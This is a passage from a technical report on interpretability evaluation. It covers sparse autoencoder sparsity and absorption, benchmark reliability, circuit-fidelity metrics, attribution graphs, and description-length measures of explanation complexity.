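An L0 above the true value also causes trouble, for a different reason. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* explains that an SAE with spare latents can reconstruct perfectly in several ways, only one of which uses the true features. In its toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, some latents were slightly wrong at an L0 of 6, and most were badly wrong at 8. In the 50-feature model, an L0 of 18 still left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged every latent.

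The damage from a low L0 is also harder to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE ended with the correct features. When they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Since nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, they propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions in the dictionary:

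c_dec = average over pairs i, j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Latents that have absorbed parts of the same features point in more similar directions. In the cooking example, the correct directions have a cosine of 0 with each other, and the tilted direction has a cosine of 0.45 with cooking. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 11.

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and compared c_dec with sparse probing. A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a few latents, so it does well when a few latents capture the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supplied the more than 100 classification tasks. In both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the probes did best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large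 models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most are too sparse.

The figure of 200 is less certain than the toy results. The c_dec curve for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b has a long flat stretch, so it is better evidence against very low values of L0 than for any particular best value. At an L0 of 750, the SAE directions suggested that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. An earlier study of the same model, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), found that single latents identified the first letter of a word best at lower values of L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two studies used different SAEs and tests, and the best L0 also varied between letters, so there may be no single "correct" L0 for a whole SAE.

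### Splitting and absorption

First letters are a good test because the correct answer is always known. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts asking for the first letter of a word and looked at which Gemma Scope SAE latents were active on that word. They compared each letter's best latent with a linear probe trained on labelled examples, and no SAE matched the probe.

One cause is feature splitting. An SAE in layer 0 had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". A probe using both latents identified the letter much better than a probe using only one. Splitting doesn't necessarily make an explanation worse, since a reader can recognise what each latent represents and may want the distinction.

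Absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3, one latent was active on most words beginning with S, and anyone reading its examples would label it "starts with S", but it was not active on "short". A second latent, which was active on variants of "short", contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent. Its activation on "short" was about five times as large as the main latent's activation on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer.

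A toy model shows why training favours this arrangement. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With one latent for each feature, the two latents contribute 0.30 to L0. If the specific latent carries both directions and the general latent stays off on those inputs, they contribute 0.25. Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so the one with the hole is sparser than the correct one at no loss of fidelity. This result depends on the two features having fixed strengths. A single latent can't match both if their strengths vary separately, and *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* varied them to keep absorption out of its results.

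To measure absorption, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked at words whose first letter the probe identified correctly. They counted the words on which the latents for that letter did not activate and one other latent, pointing partly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is still weakly active.

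Absorption matters most when someone treats a latent's inactivity as evidence that a concept is absent. A monitoring team could find a latent that is active on every example of deception the team inspects and still miss the cases that more specific latents have absorbed.

### Concepts that don't fit the design

The toy models above assume that each concept is a direction. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that every SAE design assumes concepts have a certain shape and misses concepts with a different shape.

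A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If small, medium and large amounts lie in that order along a line, a latent can be active on only "small" or only "large", but any latent active on "medium" is also active on at least one of the other two. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, so each latent is active in a wedge of directions around the origin, and concepts that differ only in distance from the origin are hard to separate. TopK also gives every token the same number of latents, although a concept that varies in ten ways needs more of them than one that is simply present or absent.

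Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these failures on artificial clusters of points. Their design, SpaDE, gives each latent a reference point and activates the latents whose points are close to the input, so the number of active latents varies with the input. SpaDE isolated concepts better than ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK on the clusters, on a small network trained on formal languages, and on an image model shown a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These tests did not include a large language model. Other researchers have found that some concepts, such as dates, are arranged in a circle, but no one knows how many concepts in a large model have awkward shapes.

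Even when concepts are directions, an SAE may not find them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive an exact solution for SAEs in a setting where the model stores overlapping features. They find that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features completely unless those features are extremely sparse, meaning each is rarely active. This is consistent with the perfect recoveries in *Sparse but Wrong*, whose main toy models place all features at right angles and so avoid overlap. Cui and colleagues propose reweighting the reconstruction error so that training favors rebuilding the true features over the mixed activations, and report that this produces clearer latents.

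### Errors of the same size that do different damage

The vertical axis of the curve is also a problem, because two replacements for a model's activations can have the same squared error and still affect its predictions differently. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, describes Gurnee's (2024) finding that the model's predictions change more when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations than when a random point at the same distance from them does.

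He measured the change by KL divergence, the average extra surprise from relying on the altered predictions instead of the original ones. On GPT-2 Small's residual stream, SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence that random points did. The gap remained when he altered only one token, so errors adding up across a text don't explain it. Shrinkage doesn't explain it either. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

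This result makes sense because most random directions probably matter little to later layers, whereas an SAE's errors include any real features it left out. Squared error doesn't measure this difference, which is one reason to report spliced loss as well.

Engels and his co-authors then found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that some of the remaining, nonlinear error is "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates. Compared with the linear part, the nonlinear part contained fewer features that the SAE had not yet learned, and SAEs trained on it did worse. If the suggestion is right, a larger dictionary may reduce the linear error but leave much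 of the nonlinear error.

### Similar scores from unrelated dictionaries

Two SAEs can also reach the same point on the curve with different dictionaries. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. It matches each direction in one dictionary to the closest direction in the other and averages the cosine similarities. In a small network trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise finds that reconstruction can appear finished while two dictionaries are barely more alike than random ones. Longer training helps, since *Timescale Separation* found similarities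 of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level in the language model Pythia-410M. So a curve that has stopped changing is weak evidence that the latents have settled.

A harsher baseline replaces the model instead of the dictionary, using a copy with random weights. *SAEBench* cites a paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) whose title states its claim, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, so any interpretable latents must come from the text, the network's structure or the SAE's own training. A high interpretability score therefore has to beat the score on a randomised copy, just as the bank's rule list has to beat "approve everyone".

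### SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs

*SAEBench* tests directly whether the curve predicts other qualities. Its researchers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They scored each SAE on eight measures, including loss recovered.

Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest case of better features with a worse curve. The design, by Bussmann and colleagues, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activations by itself. Suppose the first 1,000 latents include "starts with S" but not "short". On the word "short", this inner dictionary can represent the initial letter only by activating "starts with S", so training favors a latent that fires on every word starting with S. The full dictionary loses some reconstruction accuracy as a result.

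Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka. Yet among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures, especially at L0 values of 40 to 200. Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also generally improved the other designs' loss recovered but worsened their absorption, while Matryoshka SAEs showed only slightly more absorption.

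The weight the five wins deserve depends on how reliable the measures are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated the tests with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and checked some of them on artificial data with known features.

| Measure on which Matryoshka did best | What it tests | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Whether a general latent has holes | Not audited |
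| RAVEL | Whether one can change one fact about a city and leave another intact | Main score varied by 0.2% between seeds |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Whether a single latent identifies a known concept | Gaps below 0.035 may be noise |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents removes a classifier's bias | Fell during training for two of four SAEs at the usual setting |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one class's latents spares the others | Varied by 23% between seeds with 50 latents removed |

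The audit recommends dropping the last two measures, partly because both scores fell during training when 500 latents were removed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Without those measures, Matryoshka wins on three tests that are more credible, including absorption, the problem its design most directly addresses. The evidence for it is still good on Gemma-2-2B, but its advantage in removing spurious correlations didn't appear on Pythia-160M, and at L0 values above 200 it was often no better than the others.

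The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because David Chanin wrote the audit, was the first named author of both *A is for Absorption* and *Sparse but Wrong*, and co-wrote *SAEBench*.

### Whether SAEs beat simpler tools

A practical way to test an SAE is to use it for a task and compare the results with those of methods that don't use one. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks using a model's activations, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. SAE latents are calculated from the activations, so they can't contain information the activations lack, but the researchers hoped the latents would make the relevant information easier to find when data are scarce or poor.

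They trained probes on Gemma Scope SAE features for Gemma-2-9B, and five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, on the raw activations. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

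SAE probes did not improve the average under harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. They also tested eight tasks on inputs unlike the training data, such as translated text, and logistic regression generalised better.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". Its SAE probe relied on eight latents, including one for materials in scientific experiments, which a language model ranked as the least relevant. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score by 0.024 AUC. Denser SAEs also made better probes, while dictionary size mattered little.

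These results show that SAEs with good curves had no general advantage at this job. They are about usefulness, so they don't show that the curve ranks SAEs in the wrong order. Logistic regression needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas people may want an SAE to reveal concepts nobody has labelled. Kantamneni and colleagues tried some uses of that kind, such as spotting mislabelled data and accidental cues, and simple baselines did as well as the SAE there too. They leave open whether SAEs help with other tasks.

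### What the curve is still good for

Measuring reconstruction and L0 takes only the model and some text, with no labelled concepts, and the scores reflect every latent that is active on the text. *SAEBench* acknowledges that its labelled tests examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents, because few concepts have reliable labels.

The curve can also identify weak SAEs. ReLU SAEs trained with the L1 penalty were worst on loss recovered and also did worse than the other designs on most of the eight measures. The curve is easier to measure and would have been enough to reject this design.

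The curve's strongest advantage is precision. The audit found that no feature test separated SAEs as cleanly as squared error did. When it compared four variants of Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven were reconstruction scores. For several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who ignored the curve and ran the feature tests once could easily choose a variant by luck.

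But a precise measurement can rank SAEs by the wrong quality, as squared error does in the toy models when L0 is too low. *SAEBench* calls the curve "necessary but not sufficient", and Matryoshka's results suggest reading "necessary" loosely, since a researcher who demanded the best curve would have rejected the SAEs with the least absorption. A safer rule is to set a limit on how much an SAE may raise the model's loss, discard those that exceed it, and compare the rest on feature tests over several seeds. *SAEBench* recommends testing every design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many feature scores change with L0 and a design could otherwise score better just by being denser. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that 200 is near the best value for these models, the range should extend above 200.

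## Circuit size against fidelity

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, while a circuit describes how parts in different places work together on a task.

### Scoring one circuit

Researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are usually MLP blocks and attention heads (the separate units inside an attention block), and an edge links two nodes when one's output feeds into the other. To score a circuit, they run the model on a prompt and replace the value on every edge outside the circuit with either the edge's average over many texts or its value on a different prompt. They then measure how well the model still does the task.

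The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, uses a second prompt. In one of its tasks, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Suppose Mary is the giver in the second prompt, so the right answer there is "John". The quantity m is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", measured as the gap between their logits, the raw scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the formula for the fidelity of a circuit C in a network N, which they call faithfulness:

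f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

The empty circuit, ∅, has every edge replaced, so it behaves as the model would on the second prompt. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4, the empty circuit might have m = −4. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2 then has a fidelity of 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit with no preference between the names still has a fidelity of 0.5.

Seemingly insignificant changes to how researchers replace the values can also change fidelity scores a lot, according to work by Miller and colleagues cited in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

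### From a ranking to a curve

A researcher can get circuits of many sizes from one ranking of the edges by importance, keeping the top 1%, then the top 2%, and so on. MIB tests nine sizes between 0.1% and 50% of the edges.

The direct way to rank edges is to replace them one at a time and record how much m falls, but this takes a separate model run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change. EAP-IG improves the estimates by combining gradients from several points between the two prompts.

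Even the improved estimates can be poor at small sizes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method that removes edges step by step and retests the model, kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be faithful. Like a LIME curve, a fidelity curve from a quick ranking is only a lower bound on the fidelity possible at each size.

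Testing parts one at a time also misleads when some parts can compensate for others. GPT-2 Small has "name mover" heads, which help it pick the right name, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which made the backups look more important. When the researchers also held some later components at their original values to keep them from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. For this reason, the paper's discovery method, JuntaLearner, scores whole sets of heads together.

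### Why fidelity can exceed 100%

A circuit can do better at a task than the model it comes from, because some parts of a model reduce its preference for the right answer. Suppose three heads produce the whole preference for "Mary". Head 1 contributes +5, head 2 contributes +2 and head 3 contributes −3, so m = 4. On the second prompt, every contribution changes sign.

| Heads kept | m | Fidelity |
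|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All | 4 | 1 |

Head 3 contributes −3, so leaving it out raises the total by 3 and gives the circuit of heads 1 and 2 a fidelity of 175%. This circuit does the task better than the full model but is a poor description of the model.

The curve also depends on how the heads are ranked. Ranking by signed effect adds head 2 before head 3, and the curve climbs to 1.75 before falling to 1. Ranking by absolute effect adds head 3 before head 2, and the curve drops to 0.50 before reaching 1.

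### Two area measures

MIB summarises a curve with two areas, where C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk
CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average fidelity over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the average gap between the circuit's fidelity and 1, and lower is better. Circuit size runs from 0 to 100%, so neither measure requires an arbitrary size limit, unlike a hypervolume.

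Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes. CMD is closer to fidelity as this report uses the word. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding parts with a negative effect, as happens when head 3 joins head 1 in the example. But the 0.50 describes that circuit accurately, because the circuit favors neither name, although the model favors one.

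A method's CPR and CMD scores may also describe different circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a ranking by signed effect for CPR and a ranking by absolute effect for CMD.

In this example, which of three invented methods scores best depends on the area used to compare them. The middle columns give each method's fidelity within a range of circuit sizes.

| Method | Below 10% of edges | 10–50% | 50–100% | CPR | CMD |
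|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Q | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| R | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Q's larger circuits overshoot the full model's performance, which gives Q the best CPR and the worst CMD. R is slightly better than P on both measures, although P is much better at circuit sizes below 10%, the only sizes at which a person might be able to read the circuit. Those sizes get a tenth of the weight because they make up a tenth of the axis.

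Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a real case of this on Qwen3-1.7B, where CPR and CMD both rank a curve that rises late and overshoots above one that rises early. They propose a score that measures the area with size on a logarithmic axis. For the invented methods, if the axis starts at 0.1% of edges, sizes below 10% get two thirds of the weight. P then scores 0.84, and Q and R both score 0.67.

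### Which discovery methods lead

Arad and colleagues describe a 2025 competition on MIB, scored on private test data. The table gives CPR, then CMD, for three pairs of task and model.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
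| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

The two EAP-IG methods are baselines that predate the competition. Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble averages the scores of four methods. Nikankin and colleagues discard edges whose estimated effect changes sign across resamples of the data.

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in all three columns. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which describes the ensemble, also reports that it has the lowest CMD on the leaderboard. In these results, however, it has the lowest CMD only on multiple choice, and its average CMD over the three columns is 0.03, the same as for EAP-IG-activations.

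The method of Nikankin and colleagues beat EAP-IG-activations on two of the nine combinations it covered, tied on three and lost on four, although Arad and colleagues describe its CMD scores as especially strong. On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, it scored 0.45 against 0.13 for EAP-IG-activations. Most of the other gaps are 0.01 or 0.02, and the published tables have no error bars.

CMD can barely separate good methods on the easier tasks. A random ranking scores about 0.7, and several methods already score 0.03 or below on the names task. CPR scores cover a wider range, but much of it is above 1. The highest value in the competition tables is 3.20, for EAP-IG-inputs on the names task with Gemma-2. With the invented numbers above, a fidelity of 3.20 would mean a margin of 21.6 for "Mary" in the circuit, compared with 4 in the full model.

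Newer methods outperform some of these baselines. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds a correction for how the gradients themselves change, and gets a higher CPR and a lower CMD than EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains and evaluates MAttr on MIB's 12 combinations of task and model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat MAttr's released circuits on CMD, while MAttr had the better CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot. No single method leads on both measures. These 2026 comparisons use MIB's public test data, so their results can't simply be added to the table above.

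Fidelity measures only whether a circuit is enough for the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also replace the circuit, leave the rest of the model alone, and measure how much performance drops. A circuit with high fidelity can still fail this test if other parts of the model take over its work. In a second test, they subtract from this drop the average drop that the same replacement causes on the model's other tasks, because removing general-purpose parts would harm every task. JuntaLearner also beat MAttr on both tests.

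### Training a model to have small circuits

Searching for small circuits can only succeed if the model has them. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

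Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. A node is a neuron or a channel through which part of the model reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they trained a program to choose which nodes to delete by minimising the sum of task loss and circuit size. The program froze each deleted node at its average activation. They compared the smallest circuits that reach the same loss, normally 0.15. If that loss is in nats, it corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

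Fixing the loss in this way works like setting a minimum fidelity, so exceeding it brings no benefit. But the minimum applies to task performance, so a circuit that reaches it may still make different mistakes from the full model.

At any given loss, the weight-sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Part of this gap may come from the pruning program, which deletes nodes but not individual edges, so every nonzero weight between the surviving nodes counts towards the size. Nearly all of those weights are nonzero in a dense model, so a program that also deleted edges might find smaller circuits in it.

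When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits shrank but the models became less capable, with a higher pretraining loss. Making the model larger improved this trade-off. With the same number of nonzero weights, a larger model had both a lower pretraining loss and smaller circuits. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

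They also tried the approach on an existing dense model by training a weight-sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed a channel for quote type in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quote. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

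The follow-up paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one by one, which isn't true of dense models such as Pythia-70m. A small circuit alone does not show that its weights are simple, because each weight may also take part in many other circuits and do something different in each.

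### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model produced one token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but has latents that reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. The graph's nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and its edges represent the direct effects of one node on another.

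When the transcoder's latents replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest ones. To graph a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add "error nodes" that supply whatever the latents missed. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, so a match between outputs is no evidence that the explanation is good, and they measure how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

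The replacement and completeness scores both use the absolute value of every edge, scaled so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Suppose the output gets 0.7 of its input from a latent and 0.3 from an error node, and the latent gets 0.6 of its input from a token and 0.4 from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt, here 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging each node's share of explained input, weighted by the node's influence. The output has an influence of 1 and the latent 0.7, so the score is (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) ÷ 1.7, or about 0.66.

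On one example prompt, a graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output came from unexplained sources. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37, so comparing completeness alone would miss most of the difference.

Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them in two steps. They rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total. They then do the same for the remaining edges, with a threshold of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary choices that keep graphs readable. Varying the node threshold on one prompt, and counting pruned nodes as errors, gives a curve of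 fidelity against size:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.12 to completeness, but the last 99 nodes add only 0.04.

Error nodes can also hide the mechanism a reader wants to understand. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refuses a request for malware disguised with odd spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request.

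Neither score measures how well a graph explains the model's attention. The method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. A graph can therefore be short and score as nearly complete while missing the main mechanism.

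### What counts as one part

The measured size of a circuit depends on whether it is made up of nodes, edges or neurons. MIB compares these on one scale by counting a node as all of its outgoing edges, and one neuron in a node of 768 as 1/768 of those edges. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and a task uses two of them, the head adds 100 edges to the circuit when a method selects whole nodes, but only two when it selects edges.

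Finer units can show that a coarse circuit includes a lot of irrelevant material. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) finds that coarse methods rank components as important even when many of the neurons inside them are irrelevant to the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are already small when measured in neurons. Parameter decomposition goes further and uses pieces of the weight matrices as units. However, a circuit built from finer units usually has more of them. Gao and colleagues note that circuits built from SAE latents in one earlier study had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, while their own circuit for closing strings had 9 edges. Those numbers come from different models, tasks and units, so their ratio doesn't measure how much simpler one explanation is.

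The unit also affects the shape of a graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with a transcoder per layer has a path of seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder merges them into latents in the first layer. The merged version is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the model may use the longer chain, in which case the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism.

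The number of edges in a circuit depends on what one includes. Gao and colleagues' circuit for counting nested brackets has 4 edges in their simplified drawing, but the six channels it uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out of the description have another 1,217. Their string circuit uses 9 edges out of 41. Reporting both the edges used and the total is good practice, because a node with few other connections is probably easier to understand without looking at a particular task.

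A small circuit is also little help if its nodes are hard to interpret. Two attention heads joined by a single edge make a tiny circuit, but each head may do many unrelated jobs, and describing the edge doesn't explain them. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To check that people could understand their circuits, they chose three that looked simple and spent about a researcher-day on each.

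Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the bracket circuit, which gave stronger evidence than the edge count. In this circuit, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

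Labels for nodes can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for latents involved in addition by testing every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found numerous mistakes in labels based only on example texts. One latent they had taken to represent sums ending in 5 responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

To make large graphs readable, they group latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. The diagrams in their paper show only the groups they consider most noteworthy, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for. So the simplest versions of their explanations, the ones most people will read, have no fidelity score.

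## Description length as the measure of complexity

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to send it to someone who knows the encoding scheme but hasn't seen the explanation. It puts different kinds of parts on one scale, so we can use it to compare the complexity of ten rules with that of ten edges or ten latents, which we can't do by counting.

### Sending the rules, then the exceptions

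A two-part code sends the explanation first and then whatever the receiver needs to correct it. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation H is the one with the smallest total:

total = L(H) + log₂(1 ÷ P(data | H))

L(H) is the length of the explanation in bits. The second term measures how surprising the data are to someone who already has the explanation.

Suppose the bank's analyst wants to tell a colleague, who has 1,000 applications but not the answers, how the first network answered them. They agree on a code in which a rule with one condition takes 12 bits: 6 to name one of the forty facts, 4 to pick one of 16 thresholds, 1 for "above" or "below", and 1 for the answer. The closing "otherwise" rule needs only 1 bit, for its answer, so the three-rule list takes 25 bits. Because the list mismatches the network on a tenth of the applications, the analyst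 needs another 0.47 bits per application to convey the network's actual answers, or 469 bits for all 1,000.

| Explanation | Bits for the rules | Bits for the corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve everyone" | 1 | 971 | 972 |
| Three rules, 10% mismatches | 25 | 469 | 494 |
| Eight rules, 5% mismatches | 85 | 286 | 371 |
| Thirty rules, 10% mismatches | 349 | 469 | 818 |

The thirty-rule list has the same fidelity as the three-rule list but takes 324 more bits. A list with a separate rule for every application would need no corrections, but its rules would take about 12,000 bits, more than the 1,000 bits needed to send the answers one by one.

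This total has no λ to set, because both terms are in bits, but the number of applications plays a similar role. The eight-rule list is 60 bits longer than the three-rule list and saves 0.18 bits on every application, so its total is smaller only when there are more than about 330 applications. With 100 applications, the total is 72 bits for the three-rule list and 114 bits for the eight-rule list.

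### A limit on error instead of a sum

This dependence on the number of cases is awkward when explaining a model. A bank has only as many repayment records as it has had borrowers, but an analyst can run the network on any number of invented applicants. With enough applicants, adding any rule that removes some mismatches shortens the total description, and the shortest description is eventually a complete copy of the network.

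In rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, one instead sets a limit on error and looks for the shortest explanation within it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) take this approach to explaining neural networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Statisticians use the sum of length and error to separate a pattern from random noise in their measurements. A trained network is fully known and has no such noise, so one can treat length and error separately.

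If the analyst requires a fidelity of at least 0.90, they get the 25-bit list however many applications there are. If they require at least 0.95, they get the 85-bit list.

Another reason activations need a limit is that they are real numbers, and correcting a real number exactly could take infinitely many bits. The sender and receiver therefore have to agree on a tolerance.

### The shortest possible program

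The 12-bit rule was arbitrary, and a different code would have given different lengths. Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to remove this arbitrariness. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it.

Few strings have a program much shorter than themselves, because there are not enough short programs for all of them. By this counting argument, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) review in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, fewer than 1 string in 1,000 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself.

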